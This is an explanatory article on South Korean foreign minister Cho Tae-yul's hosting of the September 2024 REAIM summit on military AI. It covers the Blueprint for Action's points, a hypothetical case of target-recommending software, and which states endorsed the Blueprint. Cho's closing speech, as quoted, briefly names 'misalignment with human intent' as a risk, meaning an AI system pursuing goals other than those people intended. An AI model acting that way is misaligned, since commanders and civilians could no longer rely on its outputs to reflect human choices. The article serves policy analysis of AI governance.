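# Cho Tae-yul and the 2024 Seoul Summit on Responsible Military AI

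## How Cho Tae-yul came to host the Seoul summit, 2023 to August 2024

Cho Tae-yul is a South Korean career diplomat who served as foreign minister from 10 January 2024 to 18 July 2025. On 9 and 10 September 2024 he opened and closed the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul, where governments, companies, academics and civil society groups discussed how armed forces should use artificial intelligence. Sixty-one states, but not China, endorsed its outcome document, the Blueprint for Action. Their endorsement was political and not legally binding. The summit matters mainly because formal talks between governments on military AI covered only autonomous weapons, and REAIM covered the rest.

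Cho did not start the project. His predecessor, Park Jin, promised the Seoul summit in February 2023, eleven months before Cho took office.

### A trade negotiator by background

Cho joined the foreign ministry in 1979 and spent most of the next three decades on trade. The United Nations' 2016 biography, *New Permanent Representative of Republic of Korea Presents Credentials*, lists postings in Saudi Arabia, Geneva and Washington between senior trade jobs in Seoul. The Asia Business Daily's *Foreign Minister Nominee Cho Tae-yeol... Trade Expert and Ideal Candidate* reports that from 2005 to 2007 he chaired the Government Procurement Committee and a World Trade Organization dispute panel, which hears one government's complaint that another has broken trade rules. He was ambassador to Spain from 2008 to 2011 and second vice foreign minister from 2013 to 2016, a post that covered multilateral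 diplomacy and development aid.

He was then ambassador to the United Nations in New York until 2019. There he chaired the Peacebuilding Commission for its 2017 session, according to a United Nations meeting record. In December 2018 he was elected president of the board that oversees three UN development agencies, a first for South Korea according to The Korea Times (2018). The Geneva and New York posts are the most relevant to REAIM, because a chair in either place works with governments that are free to refuse. None of these biographies lists a post devoted to arms control.

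President Yoon Suk Yeol nominated Cho on 19 December 2023, when Park left to run for parliament. CSIS's *Impact Player*, a profile by a Washington think tank, expected his experience to inform policy on supply chains and trade agreements. Military AI came with the job. (He later opposed Yoon's declaration of martial law and, as Snyder (2025), in *South Korean Foreign Policy in a Polarized World*, recounts, steered foreign policy through the paralysis that followed.)

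### What military AI covers beyond weapons

Armed forces have many uses for AI besides the "killer robots" that public debate tends to start with. Diplomats call these lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina 2024), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the other uses that governments raised in consultations before the Seoul summit, including intelligence and surveillance, target recognition, electronic warfare, cyber operations, training, planning and predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

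Decision-support systems are the hardest cases for talks limited to LAWS. This software analyses data and recommends actions, such as possible targets, to a human commander. If an officer approves each strike, the weapon falls outside the definition of LAWS, so a treaty on LAWS could leave the software unregulated even though it may have selected the targets the officer sees. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, point to "The Gospel" and "Lavender", AI tools that Israel used in Gaza, and ask how far such tools influenced or even determined the choice of targets.

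However, the broader the subject a set of rules covers, the harder it is to check whether anyone follows them. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a military system uses AI at all because, as Sweijs and Romansky note, it can switch between AI and non-AI modes or receive new software after an inspection.

### The efforts already under way

When Cho took office, governments were addressing military AI through an expert group in Geneva, a declaration led by the United States, and REAIM.

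The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. The group dates from 2016 and discusses only LAWS. In 2019 it produced 11 guiding principles, none legally binding. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, an analysis of the 2023 meeting, found that the group had not moved significantly closer to a ban. By September 2024 the group had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument. France and Germany favoured a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, and regulate the others. Just Security, in a preview of the Seoul summit, named South Korea among the military states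 that opposed any new binding instrument, along with Japan, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A voluntary process outside the CCW therefore suited Seoul's position.

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and finalised it that November. The first version's 12 guidelines called for legal reviews, safeguards and oversight by senior officials of high-consequence applications such as weapons, among other measures. By September 2024, 54 states had signed. Signatories met behind closed doors, where, in Just Security's view, officials could speak more openly than at the UN. The declaration was non-binding and more specific than anything REAIM had produced.

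Washington launched its declaration at the first REAIM summit, which the Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised and South Korea co-hosted in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?* traces the idea to a 2021 letter in which the Dutch parliament asked ministries to look into the need for a legal framework. South Korea's part came out of an accord that Yoon and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, had signed in Seoul in November 2022. Kang's (2023) *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain* reported that the summit helped carry out that accord.

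The outcome was a Call to Action with 25 points (REAIM, 2023). In it, participants promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with AI, and they invite states to draw up national strategies and share good practice. One point warns that an army may be at a military disadvantage if it adopts AI too late, and may cause unintended harm if it adopts AI too early, without enough testing. The participants thus treat military AI as something states will, and perhaps should, acquire, and ask them to do so with care.

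Eighty governments attended the summit in The Hague. Just Security counted 57 that endorsed the Call, including China and the United States, while press reports said 60. Brazil, India and South Africa attended but did not endorse it, wary of building norms outside the UN. Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law at Utrecht University, told Courthouse News that the pledge had no enforcement mechanism and obscured the path to a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such a treaty, called the commitments weak. Sweijs and Romansky record another complaint, that neither the Call nor the American declaration defines "responsible".

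### Why South Korea wanted the next summit

Park Jin announced on the last day in The Hague that South Korea would hold the second summit. He gave his reasons in a speech published as *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin* (2023). He said that North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes made the misuse of AI a pressing matter for Seoul. He also said that AI was harder to control than earlier military technology because it is mainly "invisible software, not visible hardware", and that countries without advanced AI would resist controls that might stop them from developing their own. Park said South Korea's experience with earlier conferences on nuclear security and cyberspace had prepared it for the task.

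The promise also fitted a wider policy. Yoon's government called South Korea a "Global Pivotal State", meaning that it wanted to help write international rules and play a larger part in world affairs. New technology was a promising area for this because it had few rules yet. On 21 and 22 May 2024 South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes a small, partly virtual meeting about AI safety, innovation and inclusion. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, participants adopted the Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI and a statement on cooperation in safety science, and business leaders from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Samsung attended. Cho later presented the summit as the civilian counterpart of REAIM. With both events in one year, his ministry could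 claim a part in setting norms for both civilian and military AI.

### Organisers, co-hosts and consultations

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised the September summit together. Song, a professor at the country's diplomatic academy, stresses in the commentary *Achievements and Challenges of the REAIM High-Level Summit* that they prepared it jointly at every stage. A team under Ambassador Lee Won Ik handled the day-to-day work. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) reported that on 3 June Lee brought together the ministries, the three armed services, a defence research institute, the state weapons developer and the data protection authority.

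Two of the summit's five host countries joined late. *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024), the ministry's release on a 1 August briefing for foreign diplomats, lists only the Netherlands and Singapore as South Korea's partners. Kenya and the United Kingdom had joined by the opening, and the ministry's own list of hosts includes all five countries. Some press coverage, including The Asia Business Daily's *Military Use of AI is a Double-Edged Sword"… Opening of REAIM Conference* (2024), mentioned only South Korea and the Netherlands, the two countries behind the first summit. The wider group of hosts helped counter the criticism that the process looked like a mainly Western initiative, which Just Security raised after the Hague summit and again shortly before the Seoul one.

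Before the summit, South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations with local partners.

| Region | Place | Date in 2024 | Regional co-hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Singapore | 27 February | Singapore |
| South East Europe, Middle East, South Caucasus, Central Asia | Istanbul | 23 May | Türkiye |
| Europe and North America | Online | 30 May | None |
| Africa | Nairobi | 6 June | Kenya |
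| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago | 14 June | Chile and Costa Rica |

Before each in-person consultation, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, ran a one-day exercise that took participants through specific scenarios, including a military decision at a moment of high tension with little time to think. Governments then set out their national views on the risks, the application of international humanitarian law and what should come next. Afina, who attended all five consultations, found broad agreement that human involvement was the key to accountability and that poorer states needed help to build expertise. The regions differed on the "desired endgame". The Latin American meeting also went beyond the military to policing, borders and organised crime, because those were the region's more immediate security problems.

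The consultations let Seoul hear early from governments it would need in September. China and India both attended the Singapore meeting, according to the ministry's release *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024). Youn Jong Kwon, the director-general for nonproliferation and nuclear affairs, opened that meeting for South Korea. In the ministry's accounts, officials such as Youn and Lee did the visible work of preparation, and Cho's personal role began with the summit itself.

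The organisers left Russia out in 2023 because of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) reported that they did so again for Seoul. The Japan Times (2024) counted Russia among the participants that refused to back the Blueprint, but The Korea Times, Just Security and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) all say that Russia was kept out. Its exclusion meant that Russia could not block consensus in Seoul, as it can in the CCW group, where it has a seat. It also meant that whatever the summit agreed would lack the backing of a major military power that was then at war.

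### The programme and the exhibition

More than 2,000 people registered, and over 90 countries sent delegations. Over two days, three plenary sessions covered the effects of AI on peace and security, ways to put responsible use into practice, and future governance. After each plenary, participants split into smaller breakout sessions, 47 in all, to which 62 organisations contributed, as Cho said in his *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024). The most breakouts, 21, were on putting responsible use into practice, compared with 13 on peace and security, according to *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024) from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense.

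On the second day, Cho chaired a ministerial roundtable where representatives of more than 90 states gave their national positions. The Blueprint came in the closing session that followed. Companies and academics had a large share of the panels but not of the negotiations, as a group of 35 countries, including China, had negotiated the text before the summit began. Defence officials were prominent, with defence ministries leading the delegations from all four foreign co-hosts. Two other defence meetings that Seoul had scheduled for the same week made the trip worthwhile.

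South Korean arms makers also exhibited at the summit. In the lobby of the Lotte Hotel, HD Hyundai showed a model of Tenebris, a 17-metre unmanned vessel for reconnaissance near enemy lines that it was developing with the American software company Palantir. Korea Aerospace Industries and the state-run Agency for Defense Development displayed unmanned combat systems for air and land, according to The Korea Times' *HD Hyundai showcases USV technology at REAIM Summit* (2024). The foreign ministry wrote in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that the companies used the occasion to promote their products to visitors from around the world.

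The Hague summit had offered companies a similar showcase, and since slow adoption is among the risks of military AI that the process covers, there was no obvious reason to exclude manufacturers. Still, South Korea was asking other governments to accept restraints on a technology that its own firms were selling at booths downstairs. Cho and the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, toured the booths, where they looked at the model of Tenebris and watched a robot explore on its own.

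## What Cho argued in Seoul and what the Blueprint says, 9–10 September 2024

Cho gave three speeches at the summit: an opening address, a toast at the welcome reception and a closing address in which he presented the Blueprint for Action. Governments had negotiated the Blueprint beforehand, so the speeches are unlikely to have changed it. They show what he wanted from the process, and in several places he wanted more than the states had agreed to.

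### The opening speech

Cho began with the uncertainty of both the technology and the politics around it. He said military AI was "emerging as our strategist, field commander, and soldiers", and often blurred the line between those roles. Without naming an aggressor, he added that recent years had brought the most serious acts of aggression against the rules-based order. He concluded that governments needed norms for responsible AI all the more urgently.

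Cho gave the summit three tasks, the "three A's" of assessment, application and anchoring governance. Governments have to understand how AI affects peace and security before they can agree on minimum limits. They then have to put those limits into practice and find a framework to maintain them. The summit's three plenaries and the three parts of the Blueprint follow the same order.

On assessment, Cho named limits on outcomes. He said AI must not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction or undermine international peace and security, and should never threaten human civilisation. A government could accept all of these limits without changing how it buys or uses any system, since few governments believe their own AI undermines peace.

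The application part was more concrete. Cho asked participants to "break down what it means to be 'responsible'" and listed measures for them to discuss:

- legal review, to ensure that military AI complies with international law
- mechanisms to stop autonomous weapons from making life-and-death decisions without appropriate human oversight
- safeguards against misuse

Cho asked for "agile" governance because the technology moves quickly, and said that states could not build such governance without companies, academics and civil society.

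Cho also cited the Geneva Conventions, which states had adopted 75 years earlier. He said they protected human dignity in war but came only after world wars had claimed countless lives, and that states should agree on norms for AI "before our time is up". The comparison supports his point about timing better than it supports a non-binding agreement like the one he was hosting, because the Conventions are binding treaties. Cho spoke of norms and governance and never mentioned a treaty, in line with South Korea's opposition to a new binding instrument. The drafters in 1949 also knew the harms they wanted to prevent, while anyone who writes rules ahead of a technology has to guess at some of them.

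At the reception that evening he sounded calmer. In his *Welcome Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), he warned that AI's impact on military affairs could be devastating if left unchecked, but called the challenge "rather familiar", since people had put almost every invention to military use. Earlier that day he had said that military AI was developing in ways "we could scarcely have imagined". Existing law and gradual norms may be enough if the problem is familiar, but may not be if it is new. The Blueprint is much closer to treating the problem as familiar.

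### The closing speech and the AI Global Forum

In his *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024) on the second day, Cho listed three risks: unintended escalation during a conflict, failures caused by algorithmic or systemic bias, and "potentially devastating misalignment with human intent". In AI safety research, misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what people meant it to do. The term does not appear in the Blueprint, whose nearest wording is "unintended consequences". Cho weighed these risks against the prospect of more precise operations, less harm to civilians and more efficient peacekeeping. Defence minister Kim Yong-hyun had made a similar point at the opening, calling military AI a double-edged sword, according to *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024) from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

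Cho concluded that "our will and choices", not the technology, would determine the future. This claim is politically useful because it takes away governments' excuse that the technology left them no option. But it seems incomplete as a description, because a misaligned system does something nobody chose, and software that recommends targets influences the choices of the officer who uses it.

Four months earlier, Cho had worried mostly about fragmentation. In *Opening Remarks AI Global Forum* (Cho, 2024), delivered on 22 May at a meeting on civilian AI that ran alongside the AI Seoul Summit, he argued that too many separate initiatives would produce a patchwork of regulations, complicating compliance for companies and leaving civic rights unclear. He wanted "coherent and interoperable" frameworks and named innovation, safety and inclusivity as the common priorities. In September he said little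 about industry's compliance problems and much more about war, human dignity and catastrophe. He still favoured open dialogue with companies and academics, and his earlier worry about fragmentation and priority on innovation both have counterparts in the Blueprint.

### The impact of AI on peace and security (points 1–6)

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has 20 points in three parts. A short introduction calls for responsible use of military AI throughout its life cycle and for compliance with international law, "in particular, international humanitarian law". The 2023 Call to Action had referred to international law only in general terms.

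Points 2 and 3 set out benefits and risks. The benefits include better protection of civilians and better verification of arms control agreements. The risks include design flaws, biased data, malicious use, arms races, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict.

In point 4, states recognise that some "high impact applications" deserve particular attention from policymakers. These "could include" AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat operations, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The Call to Action had no such list. By listing decision-support systems alongside weapons, the states acknowledged the area that talks on LAWS leave out. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, found that these systems still had no dedicated international forum nine months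 later. Point 4 attaches no extra duty to any of these applications.

In Point 5, states stress the need to keep AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to terrorist groups. They also call it "especially crucial" to maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear wording is almost identical to that of a paper France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes. Those three governments committed themselves to maintaining such control, while the much larger group of states in Seoul only stressed its importance.

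"Informing" is a broad word that plausibly covers the warning data a president would rely on as well as the launch order. The clause still does not rule out AI in nuclear command as long as humans stay in control. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that governance in this area had remained centred on keeping a "human in the loop". According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 there were no agreed definitions or guidelines on how AI might be used in nuclear operations.

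### Implementing responsible AI (points 7–12)

The core of the second part is point 9, where states acknowledge six principles:

- (a) AI applications should be ethical and human-centric.
- (b) Their use must comply with national and international law.
- (c) Humans remain responsible and accountable, and can never transfer that responsibility to machines.
- (d) Safeguards need to make AI reliable and reduce the risk of malfunctions and unintended consequences, including from bias.
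- (e) Humans need to stay appropriately involved, which includes measures on how people judge and control the use of force.
- (f) Staff who work with AI should understand its outputs well enough to explain, trace and trust them.

This list, which is "not exhaustive", was the closest REAIM had come to defining "responsible". Sweijs and Romansky had pointed out that the Call to Action and the US Political Declaration lacked such a definition. When South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised the list two days later, it gave five of the principles and left out (a), the vaguest.

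Principle (e) leaves the most room for interpretation. The phrase "meaningful human control" is not in the Blueprint, although Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs credits the Blueprint with it on its page for the 2026 meeting. Campaigners use the phrase to demand that the person in charge be able to follow and judge what the system is doing, including at speed. "Appropriate" involvement lets each state decide what is enough, and states disagree. As *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) explains, some people want human control so that someone can be held responsible for bad outcomes, while others think that only humans can apply rules written with humans in mind. There is also growing agreement that people can exercise their judgement before they deploy a system. On that reading, even a fully autonomous weapon might satisfy principle (e).

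Points 10 and 11 cover testing and legal review. In point 10, states commit to discussing measures such as rigorous testing, verification, continuous monitoring, training and "clear accountability frameworks", but not to carrying out any of them. Common standards would be difficult in any case. In *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024), a set of expert views that draws on the Blueprint, Manoj Harjani of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University warned of fragmented testing across armed forces and considered complete interoperability unrealistic.

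In point 11, states "encourage the development of effective legal review procedures". This is less than the law already requires of many of them, since Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The encouragement may still be useful. Harjani (2025) points out in *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* that only a few countries have the capacity to carry out these reviews and that the Protocol does not define how to do them. He adds that AI is harder to review than a missile because it is a general-purpose technology and not a countable object.

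Point 12 says that efforts on responsible AI "do not hamper" research, development, experimentation and innovation. This can be read as reassurance that safety and progress are compatible, but it could also help a government resist a slower schedule for testing or deployment. It fits both Cho's emphasis on innovation in May and the interests of the arms makers in the hotel lobby.

### Future governance (points 13–20)

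The third part is mostly about how the discussion should continue. States stress that it should be open to countries at different stages of adopting AI, and that developing countries need help to take part. In point 17, they call for more discussion of how armed forces collect, store, share and delete data. Harjani doubts that outsiders will learn much about military data sets, because governments have no incentive to open them to scrutiny.

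Point 19 connects the Blueprint to other efforts, which should be "synergistic and complementary". They include the US Political Declaration, the CCW expert group, the Conference on Disarmament, a UN resolution on LAWS and REAIM's own Global Commission, an expert body that the Netherlands set up after the first summit. This is a weak answer to the fragmentation Cho had described in May, because nobody divides the work between the forums or decides which text prevails if they conflict.

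### What states commit to

Each of the 20 points completes a sentence that begins "we invite all stakeholders". In most of them the invitation is to recognise, stress, affirm, acknowledge or encourage something. The verb "commit" opens only three points:

- **Point 10:** to hold further discussions and promote dialogue on developing measures for responsible AI
- **Point 16:** to strengthen international cooperation on capacity-building
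- **Point 20:** to continue global and regional dialogue

The Blueprint uses "must" only in points 7 and 9(b), which both concern compliance with law that states already had to follow. The rest of its firmest language consists of promises to hold more talks.

The US declaration uses stronger verbs than the Blueprint. Under the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, endorsing states "will" implement its ten measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI, and will release appropriate information about how they do so. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary published at West Point, treats this as work for defence organisations as well as a political endorsement. South Korean officials said the Blueprint covered much of the same ground, according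 to Joyce Lee's Reuters report *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*. That is a fair description of the subject matter, but not of what endorsers promise to do.

In the 2023 Call to Action, participants wrote that they "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible for decisions made with AI. In the 2024 Blueprint they only acknowledged the principle, but they added that responsibility can never pass to a machine. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Lee that states were "getting more towards action", including by laying out what kind of risk assessments to make. The Blueprint lists risks in point 3 and encourages "appropriate risk reduction measures" in point 11, but it does not say what kind of risk assessments to make.

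### Cho's requests and the text

| What Cho asked for | Nearest clause | Where the text is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| No contribution to the spread of weapons of mass destruction | Point 5 | Stresses the need for prevention but names no means |
| No harm to international peace and security | Point 1 | Says AI "should" not undermine them, with no test for when it does |
| No threat to human civilisation | None; point 3 lists arms races and escalation | Does not mention the danger |
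| A breakdown of what "responsible" means | Point 9 | Gives open-ended principles without thresholds |
| Legal review | Point 11 | Encourages procedures without requiring a review |
| No life-and-death decisions by autonomous weapons without human oversight | Point 9(e) | Calls for "appropriate" involvement and sets up no mechanism |
| Safeguards against misuse | Point 6 | Aims at "irresponsible actors", which no endorser is likely to consider itself |
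| Agile governance with many kinds of participants | Points 18 and 20 | Matches closely, but creates no body and no timetable |

The Blueprint goes further than Cho did in two respects. It addresses human control over nuclear weapons, which his opening speech did not mention. Cho also asked for human oversight only of autonomous weapons, while principle (e) applies to military AI in general, including software that does not fire weapons.

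### An example: software that recommends a target

Suppose the army of a state that endorsed the Blueprint buys software that combines drone video, satellite images and phone signals. One night the software marks a house as an enemy command post and recommends an air strike. A major has to approve or reject the strike, and thirty more recommendations are waiting.

Armed forces already work in similar ways. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a British targeting system, tested at a NATO exercise in 2025, whose promoters said it could cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. It also cites reports that US forces used Palantir's Maven system with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets in Iran in 2026. Britain and the United States had both endorsed the Blueprint.

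Point 4 of the Blueprint marks the software as a high-impact application, and point 11 encourages a legal review before the army uses it. Blanchard and Bruun found it unclear whether the duty to review weapons covers software that only gives advice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025 that the duty applies whenever the software influences how forces use their weapons. The ICRC also wants developers to test the software in realistic conditions, with civilians present, and to test it again after any change to its function or effects. Under the Blueprint, the state has promised only to discuss testing.

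When the recommendation arrives, the major must comply with international humanitarian law, which point 7 reaffirms, and so must take feasible precautions to verify that the house is a military target. Under principle (f), the major should also be able to understand, trace and "trust" the recommendation. The inclusion of trust is awkward because too much trust is one of the main dangers. People tend to rely on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, and the ICRC warns that this habit, known as automation bias, is especially strong under pressure. The US declaration calls for training against automation bias, but the Blueprint does not name it.

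The Blueprint also does not say how long the major should take, or how many strikes one person can responsibly approve in a night. REAIM's earlier Call to Action asked for human oversight that bears in mind "constraints in time and capacities", but the 2024 text has no equivalent phrase. Dorsey, Bo, Bode and colleagues (2025), in *Views of members of the scientific community and civil society*, argue that human control over such software is often superficial because the software's speed and complexity limit what users can check. If the major approves every recommendation within seconds, the state could still claim "appropriate human involvement". The ICRC would rule this out, because it wants users to check each output against all other reasonably available intelligence, never rely on the output alone, and deliberately slow down at certain stages. Human Rights Watch adds that an army cannot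 use time pressure it created itself to excuse missing precautions.

Suppose the house was full of civilians. Under principle (c), humans are accountable, but the Blueprint does not specify which ones. The major approved the strike, a commander set the pace, an analyst supplied the phone data and a company trained the model. The state has agreed to discuss "clear accountability frameworks", but it has not agreed to investigate the strike, publish its findings or suspend the software until someone fixes the fault.

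## Which states endorsed the Blueprint, which did not, and how it was judged

Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint on 10 September 2024. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published that total two days later without listing the states, and said that over 90 states had attended the ministerial roundtable.

Many reports give the figure as 96 instead. Lee wrote that 96 nations had sent government representatives, but Ji Da-gyum's Korea Herald report *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) gives 96 as the number of countries the 1,952 participants came from. Some of those countries may have sent only academics or company staff, which would explain why Lee's follow-up, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, put the number of governments that attended without endorsing at roughly 30 rather than 35.

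The Blueprint's closing lines, reprinted in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), also invited other states to join later. Few, if any, did. Harjani still wrote of "more than 60" endorsers in January 2025, and he and Mei Ching Liu used the same figure a year later in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

### The endorsers

Journalists and analysts have named at least fifteen of the 61 endorsers. Ji lists South Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Switzerland, France, Pakistan, Sweden and Japan. The Readable adds Australia, DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) adds Germany, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada adds Canada. Harjani found three in South East Asia: Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines.

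Nine of the fifteen are treaty allies of the United States. The share is probably lower among all 61, since reporters tend to name large, familiar countries. The group is militarily substantial. It includes three of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, four states with nuclear weapons (the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan), and Ukraine, which was at war and rolling out AI-enabled drones.

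The Blueprint had 61 endorsers, only four more than the Call to Action in The Hague, but the membership had changed. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) listed 57 endorsers of the Call to Action, including China and Malaysia, neither of which endorsed the Blueprint. At least six of the Blueprint's endorsers must therefore have been new, among them Pakistan, Ukraine, Brunei and the Philippines. The share of attending governments that endorsed fell slightly, from 57 of 80 in The Hague to about two thirds in Seoul.

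| State | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Pakistan, Ukraine | Not among the endorsers | Endorsed |
| China | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
| Malaysia | Endorsed | Did not endorse; attendance unconfirmed |
| Israel | Not among the endorsers | Attended, did not endorse |
| India | Attended, did not endorse | Attended and did not endorse, according to one source |
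| Russia | Not invited | Not invited |

### The states that stayed out

Roughly 30 governments attended the Seoul summit but left without endorsing the Blueprint, which does not mean that all 30 rejected it. A government may dislike the text, but it may also be waiting for approval from its capital or avoid documents negotiated outside the UN.

There is fairly good evidence that Israel did not endorse the Blueprint. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that Israel attended the summit but did not endorse the document. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who spoke at the summit, wrote in Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) that Israel had not endorsed either of the REAIM documents or the US Political Declaration. Communications of the ACM's *Global Blueprint for Regulating Military AI Proving Elusive* also lists Israel among the countries that refused, but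 it is less reliable because it includes Russia, which was not invited.

The foundation is the only source reporting that India did not endorse the Blueprint. The report is plausible, since India also attended the Hague summit and withheld its endorsement there, but confirmation from the Indian or South Korean government would be better.

Seven of the ten members of ASEAN, the South East Asian bloc, had not endorsed the Blueprint by January 2025. Harjani does not say which of them attended the summit, so some may simply have been absent. In his view, Singapore's first challenge as the region's co-host was to persuade more of them to endorse it.

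Rosen attributed the split to democracies taking a more "values-driven approach" than authoritarian governments to the harms of AI. This doesn't fit the known cases very well. Israel and India are democracies and did not endorse the Blueprint, while Brunei, an absolute monarchy, did. Whether a state was using AI in a war doesn't predict its decision either, because Ukraine endorsed and Israel did not.

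### China's change of position

China had endorsed the Call to Action nineteen months earlier. It was also one of the 35 countries that negotiated the Blueprint, so it already knew the text. Its delegation attended the ministerial roundtable on the second day. Ma Shengkun, a deputy director-general for arms control at the foreign ministry, led the delegation, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). Ma was a fairly junior choice for a meeting that drew 38 ministerial-level officials.

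Ma told the summit that all countries, "especially the major powers", should be prudent with military AI, respect others' security concerns and prevent an arms race. He also encouraged risk assessment, staff training and "graded and specialized management". Most of these points were consistent with the Blueprint.

Chinese officials gave no reason for withholding their endorsement in the days that followed, so every explanation of the decision is an inference. China's embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose report Fortune published as *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). When a Chinese broadcaster asked about the summit on 11 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China's principles had been "well recognized by other parties" and that China would remain "open and constructive". The ministry's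 transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), does not mention the Blueprint. Global Times complained that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" the matter, but it gave no reason for the decision either.

Point 5 of the Blueprint, on human control over nuclear weapons, was the most noticeable addition since 2023. Fortune's headline focused on this point alone, although the Blueprint bans nothing. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) gives some support to the suspicion that the point kept China from endorsing. It reports that the White House had already disclosed that China would not commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. Experts told the outlet that China had signalled support at the UN for human control of powerful weapons but avoided direct official statements.

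Two months later, in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at a Pacific summit in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no formal agreement, but Harjani thinks their public statement still matters. The statement makes it hard to argue that China rejected the principle itself.

The clause may still have been a reason, however. The Lima statement concerned only the decision itself, while the Blueprint also covers the information behind it, and a government may not want to commit itself on that. China may also have preferred to give this assurance directly to Washington, in the hope of getting something in return, rather than in a document with 61 endorsers. No official has confirmed either possibility.

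**Military competition.** The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that observers suspect China wanted to avoid anything that might slow its military use of AI while American export controls limited its access to advanced chips. This explanation seems weaker, because the Blueprint restricts nobody's programme and point 12 protects research and development. The United States was competing too, and it endorsed the Blueprint. China also endorsed the Call to Action after Washington introduced its main chip controls in October 2022, though Washington tightened them a year later.

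**A preference for its own initiatives and the UN.** The foundation also suggests that Beijing prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements it sees as dominated by the West. The timing fits this explanation better. China had no comparable programme to promote when it endorsed the Call to Action in February 2023. By September 2024 it had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which its delegation brought up at the roundtable, and had won General Assembly approval for a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. Two weeks after the Seoul summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi attended a meeting on that resolution in New York that China co-hosted with Zambia, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation* (2024).

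China's later position also suggests that the principles were not the main obstacle. In its April 2025 submission to the UN, China wrote that humans must always bear final responsibility and should control the relevant weapons systems, that military AI should comply with international humanitarian law, and that governance should not obstruct innovation. These points all have close counterparts in the Blueprint, but China's demand that major powers not use AI to seek "absolute military advantage" does not. Point 19 of the Blueprint also acknowledges the US Political Declaration, which China has not endorsed.

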